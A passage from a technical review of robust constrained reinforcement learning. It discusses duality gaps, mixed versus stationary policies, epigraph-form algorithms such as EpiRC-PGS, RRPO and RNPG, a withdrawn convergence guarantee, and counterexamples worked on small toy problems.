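| Best stationary policy, $x=8/17$ | 1.7 | 1.889 | 1.7 |
| Always request a pause, $x=1$ | 1.455 | 1.778 | 1.727 |
| Fair coin between $x=0$ and $x=1$ | 1.727 | 1.889 | 1.727 |

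The dual value is $19/11$, about 1.727, while the best stationary policy within budget earns 1.7. The duality gap is $3/110$, or 0.027.

The duality gap is an error of only 1.6% in the value, but solving the Lagrangian exactly at the right multiplier gives either $x=0$, which breaks the budget, or $x=1$, which earns 14% less than the best stationary policy. The gap can also be wider. If $e$ could lie anywhere between almost 0 and 1, and the discount factor were close to 1, the coin toss could earn up to 12.5% more than the best stationary policy.

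*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to exhibit a gap. The example here comes from that paper, but its printed numbers need correcting. The paper requires the worst-case total time in the paused state to reach a threshold, printed as 1. No policy can meet that threshold, since even one that always requests a pause guarantees only $2/9$, and the paper's own condition for meeting it would need pauses to be requested with probability 8. The budget of $17/9$ on running time used here corresponds to a threshold of $1/9$, because running and paused time add up to 2.

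At that threshold, the paper's formulas give $1/2$ for the constrained optimum and $-5/11$ for the dual value, although the machine's reward is never negative. The paper reports the difference, $21/22$, as the duality gap. But the dual value is an upper bound on the constrained optimum, so it cannot be the smaller of the two. With the threshold set to $1/9$, the same formulas give $17/10$ for the optimum and $19/11$ for the dual value, which is consistent with the bound. The paper is therefore correct that strong duality can fail for stationary policies, and the machine with this new threshold is an example.

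Ma and colleagues add that a primal-dual algorithm can still find the right policy when there is a duality gap. On the pausing machine, for example, the schedule with a fast multiplier and a slow policy reaches $x=8/17$.

### Mixed policies close the gap

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves that strong duality holds. It appeared a year before Ma and colleagues published their example. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of policy. Zhang and colleagues allow mixed policies, which here draw one deterministic policy from a list for each episode.

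They define the worst-case reward of a mixed policy as the weighted average of the worst-case rewards of the policies on its list, and likewise for the cost. If $\alpha_i$ is the probability of drawing policy $\pi_i$, the problem is

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_i\alpha_i\min_{P}R(\pi_i,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\alpha_i\max_{P}C(\pi_i,P)\le b.$$

The objective and constraints are now linear in the probabilities $\alpha_i$, however complicated the worst cases are. The problem is again a linear program, with one unknown for each deterministic policy, so strong duality holds. Zhang and colleagues assume Slater's condition, which the pausing machine meets because always requesting a pause leaves $1/9$ of the budget unused. With one budget, an optimal mixture needs at most two policies, and each further budget can add one more.

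Mixing policies does not change the machine's dual value. For a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian of a mixture is an average of its members' Lagrangians, so it cannot exceed the best member's, and the upper bound stays at $19/11$. However, mixing adds a policy that reaches this bound. The fair coin in the table earns $19/11$ and exactly meets the budget.

Averaging the separate worst cases lets the adversary see the draw before choosing a kernel. For a real system with one fixed kernel, this is pessimistic but safe, because the true reward is no lower than the formula gives and the true cost is no higher.

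Ma and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues have redefined the problem, since the usual definition allows policies that randomise at every step and theirs allows only a random draw among deterministic policies. This restriction can lower the guaranteed reward. For example, a different machine, again with $\gamma=0.5$ and $e$ between 0.25 and 0.75, either works at each step, with reward 1 and cost 1, or rests, with neither. After a rest, it must work at the next step with probability $e$; otherwise the policy chooses freely again. Resting with probability one half at each free choice guarantees a reward of $18/17$, about 1.06, at a worst-case cost of $22/19$, about 1.16. With a cost budget of $22/19$, the best mixture of always working and always resting guarantees a reward of only 0.97.

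On this second machine, the curve of reward against cost bends the other way. Stationary policies have no duality gap there, but the mixture of deterministic policies does worse than they do. Adding randomised stationary policies to the list avoids both problems. The same linear argument still applies, and the optimum is at least as good as that of either class.

### A game between the policy and the multiplier

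To find a good mixture without listing every deterministic policy, Zhang and colleagues treat the Lagrangian as the score in a repeated two-player game. One player chooses policies to raise the score, and the other chooses multipliers to lower it. Each round goes as follows.

1. The policy player finds a deterministic policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the current multiplier. This is called the best response.
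2. The program forms the mixed policy that draws uniformly from all the policies found so far, and averages the multipliers used so far.
3. It computes the highest Lagrangian value that any policy reaches at the average multiplier, and the lowest value that any multiplier gives for the mixed policy. If the two are close enough, it stops and returns the mixed policy.
4. Otherwise the multiplier player adjusts the multiplier with a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average score approaches that of the best fixed multiplier in hindsight.

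The two values in step 3 bracket the optimum, so the algorithm can check its progress. With standard no-regret methods, the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

On the pausing machine, the best response is never to pause while the multiplier is below $27/11$ and always to pause once it is above. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and each round rises by the amount overspent or falls by the amount underspent, which is $1/9$ in either case. It climbs for 23 rounds and then alternates between 2.44 and 2.56, while the policy alternates between never pausing and always pausing. Returning the latest policy is therefore not useful, but the average over rounds approaches an equal mix of the two. After 1,000 rounds, the mixed policy exceeds the budget by about 0.0024 because of the initial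 climb.

The average has to be over whole episodes. Averaging the action probabilities instead would give the stationary policy with $x=0.5$. This policy meets the budget here but guarantees only 1.684, less than $x=8/17$ does, and no theorem ensures that such an average will meet the budget on other problems. Using the mixed policy also requires storing every policy it may draw, which is awkward if each one is a large neural network.

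### Why greedy improvement fails

This game depends on the best response, and Zhang and colleagues found no general way to compute it. For an ordinary MDP, a robust MDP or a constrained MDP at a fixed multiplier, one would use greedy improvement, which keeps a table of state values and repeatedly switches to the action that looks best in each state. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) likewise notes that robust value iteration cannot find the best policy for the Lagrangian even when the multiplier is fixed.

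A small example shows why. From a start state, a robot reaches a workshop with some probability between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise the episode ends with no reward or cost. In the workshop, a bold action earns 7 at a cost of 4, and a careful action earns 2 at no cost. Either action ends the episode. With a multiplier of 1 and no discounting, the bold action is worth $7-4=3$ in the workshop and the careful action is worth 2, so greedy improvement chooses the bold one. From the start state, the worst case for the reward is that the robot reaches the workshop with probability 0.5, and the worst case for the cost is that it does so with probability 1. The bold action is then worth $3.5-4=-0.5$, which is less than the careful action's value of 1.

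The right action in the workshop thus depends on where the episode started. Separate tables for reward and cost wouldn't fix this, because they wouldn't determine how much weight to give each one.

Zhang and colleagues turn the difficulty into an impossibility theorem. They consider update rules that recompute a table of combined values, $R-\lambda C$, from the previous table. No such rule can have both of the following properties for every policy and multiplier:

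- in each state, the updated value is a weighted average of one number per action, with the policy's action probabilities as weights;
- each update shrinks errors by at least the factor $\gamma$, and the table settles at the policy's true combined values.

Greedy improvement works because of the first property, but this property conflicts with the second. Suppose the bold action earns 6 instead of 7. Both policies then have a combined value of 2 in the workshop. They also do the same thing at the start, so any such rule would have to give them the same value there, even though their true values at the start are $-1$ and 1.

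The printed proof uses a different example, which contains a sign error. Zhang and colleagues state each constraint as a total that must reach a threshold, but their Lagrangian subtracts the surplus weighted by the multiplier, so it penalises a policy for meeting the constraint. Once the sign is corrected, their example no longer contradicts the two properties. The workshop example still contradicts them, so the theorem holds. It rules out a family of methods that update one state at a time, but it doesn't show that every method must fail, and Zhang and colleagues leave gradient methods as an open question.

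### The case they can solve

For contamination sets, Zhang and colleagues get a complete algorithm by also assuming a fail state. The process can never leave this state, where the reward is zero and every constraint total is as bad as it can be. For a cost with a budget, this means that a failed system keeps incurring the maximum cost at every step.

The worst contamination is then a jump to the fail state for every policy, both for the reward and for every constraint. Finding the best response means solving an ordinary MDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the contamination probability, so greedy improvement works again.

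The assumption simplifies the problem more than Zhang and colleagues say. If one kernel is the worst for every policy and every total, the uncertainty set can be replaced by that kernel alone. The RCMDP is then an ordinary constrained MDP, with no duality gap even for stationary policies, and the linear program for a single kernel solves it. The mixture is a convenience here for state spaces too large for a linear program.

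The assumption also excludes many natural cases. A robot that switches itself off earns no further reward but also causes no further collisions. Switching off is therefore the worst outcome for the reward and the best for the cost, as in the workshop example, so the two worst kernels differ again.

### The car-racing test

Zhang and colleagues tested this algorithm on a simulated racing car. Its controller receives a 96-by-96-pixel image of the track and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. The track has 281 tiles. Passing each tile adds about 3.6 to the reward, and each time step subtracts 0.1. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

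The experiments compared three discount factors during training: 0.95, which corresponds to no robustness, and 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to contamination of about 2.6% and 5.3%. Each version ran for 25 rounds, enough to bring the difference in the stopping test below 0.01, and returned the uniform mixture of its 25 policies. The tests then changed the car's power, inertia, braking strength or steering angle, and measured the reward and both constraints with the original discount factor of 0.95, averaging over three random seeds.

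They report that the versions with smaller discount factors met the constraints under more of these changes, and sometimes earned more reward when the steering changed. They show the results only in charts and give no numbers for how often or by how much any version missed a constraint.

The constraints are odd for a safety test. The discounted count of braking steps must be at least 2, and the discounted total distance from the centre of the lane, on a scale from 0 to 10, must be at least 4. With $\gamma=0.95$, this means braking on about a tenth of the steps and straying from the centre by about 2% of the scale. A car that swerves more after a change in steering could satisfy the second constraint more easily. The printed algorithm has the same sign problem as the Lagrangian, so it would discourage both behaviours. Higher totals count as better in the charts, but the paper doesn't specify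 which sign the code used.

The changes to the car also lie outside the uncertainty set. With 5.3% contamination, every kernel in the set must give each next state at least 94.7% of its nominal probability. If the simulator is deterministic, the car must end up exactly where the nominal car would at least 94.7% of the time, but a car with a stronger engine almost never would. The robust guarantee therefore doesn't explain any improvement in the test, which is a side effect of planning over a shorter horizon.

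### When a mixed policy is acceptable

Zhang and colleagues describe the constraints in this test as hard, but they check whether the average of 25 policies meets them. A mixture of policies can meet a budget on average even if some of the policies exceed it every time they run. On the pausing machine, half the episodes follow a policy that never pauses and has a cost of 2 whatever $e$ is.

Individual runs often exceed the budget under both the coin toss and the stationary policy. At $e=0.25$, about 71% of runs exceed 1.889 under the coin toss, compared with 69% under the stationary policy with $x=8/17$. At $e=0.5$ the difference is larger, 56% to 45%. Changing the constraint, for example to a limit on each run, would address this better than changing the class of policies.

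The two policies differ more in when the overspending becomes predictable. Under the stationary policy, every episode starts with the same expected cost, which is within budget, and chance determines whether the actual cost exceeds the budget. Under the coin toss, the operator knows after the draw and before the machine starts that this episode will exceed the budget. If the cost falls on a passenger or a patient, it is hard to defend starting such an episode on the grounds that the next one will probably be within budget. An inspector who examined the never-pausing policy by itself would also be right to reject it.

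Where costs add up across episodes, as with energy use or wear on a fleet, the objection is much weaker, but it matters how often the policy is drawn. If a company drew once for each machine and left the chosen policy installed, about half its machines would be permanently over budget. Even with a fresh draw for each episode, there is a 17% chance that seven or more out of ten episodes will have no pausing. Alternating between the two policies avoids this risk, since the expected cost of each pair of episodes is then exactly on budget at $e=0.25$ and below it at higher values. It also removes the temptation to redraw until the policy with the higher reward comes up.

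For this machine, the coin toss raises the guaranteed reward only from 1.7 to 1.727, and the resulting policy breaks the budget in half of all episodes. The stationary policy therefore looks like the better choice, unless the budget only has to hold on average over many runs. Where the gap is nearer 12%, mixing is more worth considering, as are policies that track how much of the budget is left.

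## Algorithms that do without the Lagrangian

The duality gap limits the Lagrangian method even when an algorithm solves the Lagrangian problem exactly, and solving it is a separate difficulty. With one kernel and a fixed multiplier, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and a gradient method can reach the best policy. Kitamura and colleagues showed that with only two kernels, a gradient method can stop at a much worse policy.

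The pausing machine has a mild form of this trap, because the dip in its Lagrangian keeps a gradient method at whichever end it starts from. At the best multiplier, $27/11$, the two ends are equally good, so the trap does no harm. Kitamura and colleagues wanted an example in which the trap does harm even at the best multiplier.

### When the gradients cancel

With the signs converted, the example has four states and two actions, active and passive. In state 1, the active action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the passive action gives neither. Both lead to state 2, where every step has a cost of 1 and no reward. The active action in state 2 leads back to state 1 under kernel A but stays in state 2 under kernel B. The passive action stays in state 2 under both kernels. The other two states, where the actions have no effect, ensure that kernel A always gives the lowest reward and kernel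 B the highest cost. The process is equally likely to start in any of the four states.

Take $\gamma=0.9$, a multiplier of 1 and a policy that is always passive. Using the active action in state 1 adds 1 to the reward under kernel A and 1 to the cost under kernel B, so the Lagrangian doesn't change. Using it in state 2 has no effect either, because under kernel A the process returns to state 1, where the policy is passive and earns nothing, and under kernel B it stays in state 2. Following the gradient therefore changes neither action.

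Changing both actions together is a large improvement. Under kernel A, the process alternates between the two states and earns a reward of 1 every second step, which raises the expected reward by 2.5. The expected cost under kernel B rises by only 0.25.

The trap depends on having two kernels. If kernel A also determined the cost, returning to state 1 would avoid some of the cost of state 2, and the gradient would point toward returning.

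With exactly these numbers, a random nudge could free the algorithm. Kitamura and colleagues therefore make the passive action slightly better, by an amount $\delta$, so that every nearby policy is worse and the algorithm returns to the passive one. They state that the resulting loss in the Lagrangian is at least

$$\frac{3\gamma}{16(1-\gamma)},$$

which is 1.69 for $\gamma=0.9$, where the total reward and total cost are each at most about 10. The value printed in the proof, $\delta=\gamma/4$, guarantees only a third of that loss, but $\delta=\gamma/12$ gives all of it. They also prove that for some budget the multiplier used here is the best one, so a better choice of multiplier would not remove the trap.

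### A reward target instead of a price

Kitamura and colleagues replaced the Lagrangian with the epigraph form, a standard rewriting in constrained optimisation. It sets a reward target $y$ and measures how badly a policy fails its worst requirement:

$$\Delta_y(\pi)=\max\Big\{\,y-\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P),\;\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}C(\pi,P)-b\Big\}.$$

The first term is the shortfall from the target, and the second is the budget violation. Each additional cost adds a term. If some policy brings $\Delta_y$ to zero or below, the target is achievable within the budget. The highest achievable target is the constrained optimum, and any policy that minimises $\Delta_y$ at that target is optimal. This holds even with a duality gap, and the answer is a single stationary policy.

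On the pausing machine, a target of 1.8 is too high, because even the best compromise, $x=0.344$, misses both the target and the budget by 0.029. A target of 1.6 is too low, because $x=0.606$ beats both by 0.030. At 1.7, the policy with $x=8/17$ meets both exactly.

Their algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, has two loops. The outer loop finds the best target by bisection:

1. Start with the range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest total possible when rewards are at most 1, and try the midpoint as the target.
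2. Run the inner loop to make $\Delta_y$ as small as possible.
3. If the result is positive, the target was too high, so keep the lower half of the range. Otherwise keep the upper half, and repeat.

On the pausing machine, the targets are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.625, 1.6875 and so on, converging to 1.7. Ten rounds reduce the width of the range from 2 to about 0.002.

The inner loop changes the policy. At each step it computes the worst-case reward and every worst-case cost, picks the requirement that the policy violates most, and takes a gradient step on that requirement alone, so it never adds the reward gradient to a cost gradient. It returns the best policy it visited, so it doesn't need to store and average old policies.

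Kitamura and colleagues claimed that this finds an $\epsilon$-optimal policy after about $\epsilon^{-4}$ worst-case evaluations, assuming that the process can start in any state. They have since withdrawn the guarantee because the proof that the inner loop cannot get stuck contains an error. The epigraph form and the bisection are still correct if another method solves the inner problem.

Near the solution, the shortfall and the violation are usually almost equal, so the inner loop alternates between reward steps and cost steps. These steps can cancel each other, much as gradients do when they are added.

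Even before the withdrawal, the bound was mainly of theoretical interest. Ten times the accuracy requires 10,000 times as many evaluations, and for a finite set of kernels the bound on total computation includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^{14}$, which is $10^{14}$ when $\gamma=0.9$.

### The experiments with EpiRC-PGS

The experiments don't depend on the proof. Kitamura and colleagues generated small random problems with five constraints and compared EpiRC-PGS with a Lagrangian method, averaging over ten random seeds. One group of problems had a set of five kernels, another had a rectangular set based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a third had a single kernel. The problems with uncertain kernels had at most seven states and four actions.

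EpiRC-PGS quickly found a feasible policy with a good objective value in all three groups of problems. The Lagrangian method found no feasible policy in the Kullback-Leibler problems. In the problems with five kernels, averaging the action probabilities of the Lagrangian method's successive policies did not produce a feasible policy.

This comparison leaves out the strongest Lagrangian alternative, a mixed policy over the past policies, which has the theoretical support that averaging action probabilities lacks. We also can't tell from the experiments how close EpiRC-PGS came to the optimum when the kernel was uncertain, because only the single-kernel problems had a linear program to supply the true optimum. EpiRC-PGS came close to the optimum on those problems.

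### Moving the target during training

Bisection solves a complete inner problem for every target, so it uses much of its computation on targets it then discards. Ma and colleagues avoid this in Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) by changing the target while training the policy.

RRPO adapts CRPO, a 2021 method by Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan for constrained problems with one kernel. CRPO improves the cost when the policy is over budget and the reward when it isn't. Near the budget it can oscillate, and it has no record of the best reward that a feasible policy has achieved. RRPO adds a reward target as that record. In each round it estimates the worst-case reward and costs, and then does one of three things, with a tolerance $\delta$:

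- If every cost is at most $\delta$ over its budget and the reward is at most $\delta$ below the target, it saves the policy and makes its reward the new target.
- If some cost is more than $\delta$ over budget, it takes a step to lower that cost.
- If the costs are acceptable but the reward is more than $\delta$ below the target, it takes a step to raise the reward.

The steps are natural policy gradient steps, which have the same form as the mirror descent update described earlier.

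As printed, RRPO with exact evaluation would stop improving at the first policy it saved. Saving a policy doesn't change it, so in the next round the algorithm evaluates the same policy, finds that it meets the target just set, and saves it again. A working version needs a change, such as setting the new target more than $\delta$ above the current reward so that a reward step follows. On the pausing machine, that version would make pauses rarer until the cost exceeded the budget by more than $\delta$, then make them more frequent, and end up near $x=8/17$.

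### An error that more training can't remove

Ma and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the expected loss of worst-case reward is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus a term proportional to the diameter $c$ of the uncertainty set. This diameter is the greatest total variation distance (half the L1 distance) between two next-state distributions that the set allows for the same state and action. An L1 ball of radius 0.2 typically has a diameter of 0.2 by this measure. Apart from the $c$ term, reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ rounds. Each round takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples to estimate the values, for a total of about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples.

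The first version of the paper had no $c$ term. Public discussion during the OpenReview process uncovered a mistake in the proof, which had bounded the advantage function incorrectly where it is negative. Ma and colleagues corrected the theorem by assuming a bounded diameter and adding the extra error term, which further training does not remove. The same term enters the tolerance $\delta$, so the final policy may also exceed its budget by an amount proportional to $c$.

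This weakens the result more than it may seem to. Suppose a designer ignores the uncertainty set and solves the ordinary constrained MDP for the nominal model. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the total for any given policy differs between two kernels in the set by at most

$$\frac{\gamma c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The nominal solution therefore exceeds the budget by at most a multiple of $c$ under any kernel in the set. Its worst-case reward is within a multiple of $c$ of the robust optimum, because the best robust policy also stays within budget under the nominal model. So a non-robust algorithm has a guarantee of the same form, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge for CRPO. The extra error can be large, since with $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=0.01$ the expression above equals 99, while no total can exceed 100.

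The theorem also requires accurate value estimates and assumes that, under any policy's worst kernel, the process visits every state with at least some fixed probability. Starting each episode in a random state ensures this.

### A short path and a safe one

The evidence for RRPO is therefore mostly experimental. Ma and colleagues trained it on a grid of four rows and six columns, where an agent has to reach a target square. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target, loses 1 for entering a blocked square and loses 0.1 for any other move. The cost counts attempts to leave the grid or enter a blocked square, and the budget for its discounted total is 0.2. Moves always succeed in training, but in the test the agent sometimes slips. A short route to the target passes close to the blocked squares, while a longer one avoids them.

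RRPO learned the longer route and CRPO the shorter one, as one would hope. However, the uncertainty set used in training was unusual because it only requires entries to sum to one and stay within a given distance of the nominal probabilities, which doesn't rule out negative entries. Including impossible kernels can only make the policy more cautious, so it doesn't endanger the constraint, but it may explain part of RRPO's preference for the longer route.

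The other test was Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill and loses 1 for every step. Ma and colleagues report that RRPO was robust and safe across their experiments and outperformed CRPO, which could break the constraint in the worst case. CRPO was the only other method they compared, and it ignores model error, so the tests support planning for the worst case but don't show whether the moving target helps. Testing that would require comparing RRPO with a version of CRPO that uses worst-case values.

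### A fixed target and no bisection

In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Sourav Ganguly and colleagues go further and never move the target. Their algorithm, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), minimises

$$\max\Big\{\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\Big),\;\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}C(\pi,P)-b\Big\},$$

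where $\kappa$ is a large constant. This is the epigraph form with the target fixed at the highest conceivable total and the shortfall divided by $\kappa$. Because the division makes the shortfall small, any substantial violation of the budget is the larger term and the algorithm works on the cost. Once the policy is within budget, it works on the reward. Each round takes one natural policy gradient step on the larger term, and the algorithm finally returns the visited policy with the lowest maximum.

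Avoiding the bisection introduces a slight bias. At the minimum the two terms are usually equal, so the policy is over budget by the scaled shortfall. On the pausing machine with $\kappa=50$, the minimum is at $x=0.445$, where the worst-case cost is 1.895, about 0.006 over budget. A larger $\kappa$ reduces the excess. Alternatively, the algorithm can aim for a budget lowered by some margin $\xi$, which is how Ganguly and colleagues obtain a policy that never exceeds the real budget.

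RNPG is claimed to need about $\epsilon^{-2}$ rounds to find a policy that is within budget and within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. This claim depends on three assumptions that are much stronger than they look.

One assumption is that the best policy is under budget by at least $\xi$, with $\xi$ known. The usual condition is only that *some* policy is under budget. If each state-action pair has its own uncertainty set and every state can occur at the start, any policy that earns less than the best unconstrained one can gain reward through a small change in a single state. Because the best policy is under budget, a small enough change would keep it there. It must therefore already be optimal without the budget, so robust value iteration could have found the same reward by ignoring the constraint. Without this assumption, the claim weakens to about $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds for a policy that may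 exceed its budget by $\epsilon$.

Another assumption requires $\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta P_0(s'\mid s,a)$ for every kernel $P$ in the set, where $P_0$ is the nominal model and $\beta<1$. No kernel can therefore make a transition $1/\gamma$ or more times as likely as it is under the nominal model. If $\gamma=0.9$ and a failure has a nominal probability of 1%, no kernel in the set can give it a probability of 1.2%. This is far more restrictive than Ganguly and colleagues' description of the assumption, which is that the nominal model must allow every transition that the other kernels allow.

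The last assumption is that one policy minimises the expression above from every starting state. Budgets usually prevent this. From the paused state, the machine's total cost is at most 1 whatever the policy does, so the best policy never requests a pause. From the running state, the best policy has to request some pauses. The proof also requires the best policy to be at least as good as the current one, from every later state, on whichever single quantity is being improved, but the assumption only covers the larger of the two quantities.

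The pausing machine thus satisfies only the assumption about probabilities, and it does so because its discount factor is low, at 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but RNPG would probably still solve the problem, since $x$ is the only variable to adjust and the two terms push it in opposite directions.

### How much time the bisection takes

Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG with EpiRC-PGS on four small problems, with $\kappa=50$ throughout and no knowledge of $\xi$. In one, a swimmer chooses between the two ends of a river that becomes more dangerous downstream. Another, Garnet, is a randomly generated problem with 15 states and 20 actions. The table gives run times in seconds.

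| Problem | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma=0.9$ | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma=0.99$ | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma=0.995$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 49 | 191 | 229 | 290 |
| Garnet | 78 | 290 | 316 | 453 |
| Frozen lake | 160 | 454 | 561 | 620 |
| Garbage collector | 177 | 345 | 400 | 490 |

RNPG was between 1.9 and 3.9 times as fast as EpiRC-PGS at $\gamma=0.9$, and between 2.8 and 6 times as fast at $\gamma=0.995$. The table gives only one time for RNPG on each problem and doesn't state the discount factor used, so the ratios at high discount factors may overstate RNPG's advantage. RNPG should save some time because it doesn't need EpiRC-PGS's bisection over ten targets. A variant of RNPG that uses the same kind of gradient step as EpiRC-PGS was also faster than EpiRC-PGS, which suggests that most of the saving comes from dropping the bisection.

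The paper also reports that RNPG earned more than EpiRC-PGS on Garnet while staying feasible, and that it was the only method to find a feasible policy for the river. I wouldn't give much weight to the river result. The timing runs gave EpiRC-PGS 100 inner steps per target, whereas Kitamura and colleagues used 1,000 or 10,000 in their own experiments. If the river test also used 100 steps, the inner loop may have stopped too early.

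Ganguly and colleagues also argue that bisection fails when value estimates are noisy, as they often are with neural networks. If the search misjudges one target, it discards the half of the range that contains the answer and never returns to it. This is a fair concern for large errors. For small ones, Kitamura and colleagues show that the bisection's final error is at most twice the sum of the evaluation error and the inner loop's error, plus the width of the remaining range. In a cart-and-pole test with approximate values, a version of RNPG was the only method to meet the constraint, and it earned more reward than a robust version of CRPO.

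### What each method updates and assumes

All three methods follow the gradient of one quantity at a time and return a single stationary policy, so the duality gap doesn't affect them. In each round, all three need an accurate worst-case value for the reward and every cost.

| | EpiRC-PGS | RRPO | RNPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a step improves | The larger of the shortfall and the violation | A cost that is over budget, otherwise a reward below target | The larger of the scaled shortfall and the violation |
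| Reward target | Found by bisection | Reward of the last saved policy | Highest conceivable total |
| Further assumptions | Every state can be the starting state | The process visits every state under every worst kernel; the set has a bounded diameter | Probabilities stay close to nominal; one policy is best from every state; the best policy has slack |
| Claimed effort | About $\epsilon^{-4}$ evaluations (withdrawn) | About $\epsilon^{-2}$ rounds, plus an error proportional to $c$ | About $\epsilon^{-2}$ rounds, or $\epsilon^{-4}$ without the slack |

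RNPG looks like the most practical of the three because it has no outer loop and the fewest components, but the theorems don't give good reason to trust its output. With a rectangular set, a designer can compute the finished policy's worst-case cost directly, but it is harder to determine how much reward the policy gives up. Robust value iteration without the budget gives an upper limit on the reward any policy can guarantee. For the pausing machine that limit is 2, so a feasible policy that guarantees 1.7 can be at most 15% below the best.

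## The withdrawn guarantee and the hardness result of 2026

EpiRC-PGS seemed to be the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for an RCMDP, and the guarantee covered almost any uncertainty set for which a program can compute worst-case values. The paper by Kitamura and colleagues now opens with an erratum that withdraws the theorem that every stationary point of the inner problem is globally optimal. As a result, the main corollary, that the algorithm reaches an $\epsilon$-optimal policy after about $\epsilon^{-4}$ evaluations, is no longer proven.

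The erratum refers readers to Appendix B.2 of *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) for details. The appendix refutes the same proof with the same counterexample. Kitamura wrote the paper with new coauthors, including Arnob Ghosh, who had also worked on RNPG.

### The false step

The withdrawn claim is true for a single kernel and a single cost. If every state can be the starting state and no small change to a policy lowers its expected cost, then no other policy does better. But $\Delta_y$, which the inner loop minimises, is the largest of many such functions, one for each pair of kernel and requirement. When several tie for largest, a policy counts as stationary if some weighted average of their gradients allows no improvement.

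The single-kernel result shows that at a suboptimal policy, each of the tied gradients allows an improvement on its own. The proof required the same to hold for their averages, and it assumed the two statements were equivalent.

A small example shows that they aren't. Let $x$ be any number from $-1$ to $1$, and let $y$ be either $-1$ or $1$. The largest possible value of $xy$ is 1 for either $y$, so the minimum over $y$ of the maximum over $x$ is 1. If $y$ can also take the values in between, $y=0$ makes the product zero for every $x$, and the minimum falls to 0. Here $y$ stands for the gradient and $x$ for the change in policy, so an improvement is possible when the slope is $1$ or $-1$ but not when it is their average. The proof had relied on Sion's minimax theorem, which needs a convex set of gradients, and a set of two points isn't convex.

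Kitamura's 2024 paper set out to repair a proof published in 2023 by Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik for robust MDPs without budgets. The 2023 proof gives an upper bound on a policy's loss that is never positive. Since the loss is never negative, the bound can hold only when both are zero.

### A policy that every small change makes worse

Kitamura and colleagues show that the proof's conclusion is false, as well as the proof being wrong, with an example that has three states, two actions and two possible kernels. The example has no budget, only a worst-case cost to minimise, which is also what EpiRC-PGS minimises when it works on a violated constraint.

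Two of the three states are rooms, and each visit to the third incurs a cost of 1. Under kernel A, action 1 leads to room 1 from either room. Action 2 leads from room 1 to the costly state and keeps the process in room 2 if it is already there. The costly state leads to room 2. Kernel B is the same with the rooms swapped. The discount factor is 0.9, and the process starts in each room with probability 0.45 and in the costly state with probability 0.1.

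A policy that always takes action 1 never enters the costly state, so its only cost is the 0.1 from starting there. A policy that always takes action 2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505, because it visits the costly state once if it starts in the wrong room.

Suppose this second policy takes action 1 in room 1 1% of the time. Under kernel B, room 1 was safe, but the process now sometimes leaves it for room 2, where action 2 leads to the costly state. The worst-case cost rises to about 0.577. The same change in room 2 raises the cost equally under kernel A. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin in both rooms gives a cost of 1.94. If the policy changes equally in both rooms, the cost doesn't fall below 0.505 again until the policy takes action 1 about 95% of the time.

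Always taking action 2 is therefore a local minimum with five times the best achievable cost. Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient descent from there, with a small enough step size $\eta$, never changes any action probability by more than $3\eta$. In this example, starting from the coin toss would avoid that minimum, since the steps move towards action 1. But no efficient method of choosing starting points works on every problem unless P = NP, because the search itself is NP-hard.

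### When gradient descent does work

Kitamura and colleagues also prove that every stationary point is optimal if every state can be the starting state and either of two conditions holds for every policy:

- only one transition kernel is the worst for that policy;
- among the models that tie for worst, one gives the highest expected cost for every action in every state.

Under either condition, any action that improves on the policy in the relevant worst case doesn't conflict with the action needed under another tied kernel. Gradient descent then needs about $\epsilon^{-4}$ updates, the rate in the withdrawn corollary, though the bound includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^{18}$.

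Problems with uncertain costs and a known kernel satisfy the uniqueness condition. Problems that impose a suitable penalty on the adversary for leaving the nominal model also satisfy it, since the penalty can make the worst kernel unique. Robust MDPs without budgets satisfy the other condition when each state-action pair has its own uncertainty set.

It also holds for some sets in which all transitions depend on a few factors. Each state-action pair has known probabilities over the factors, and each factor has an uncertain distribution over next states. Treating the factors as extra states turns this into an ordinary rectangular problem. This depends on the factor weights being probabilities. Grand-Clément shows that under a looser definition, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard with a single factor.

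No one has yet proved or disproved that every stationary point is optimal for sets that link the actions in a state. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that this is true, and they give one example that satisfies neither condition but has no bad stationary points.

An RCMDP usually violates both conditions. At the solution of the pausing machine, the reward shortfall at $e=0.75$ equals the budget violation at $e=0.25$, and requesting more pauses reduces the violation but increases the shortfall. Gradient steps still find the solution because the shortfall only rises with $x$ and the violation only falls, so there is only one minimum. With more states, a single minimum is no longer guaranteed.

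### Turning a logic puzzle into an RCMDP

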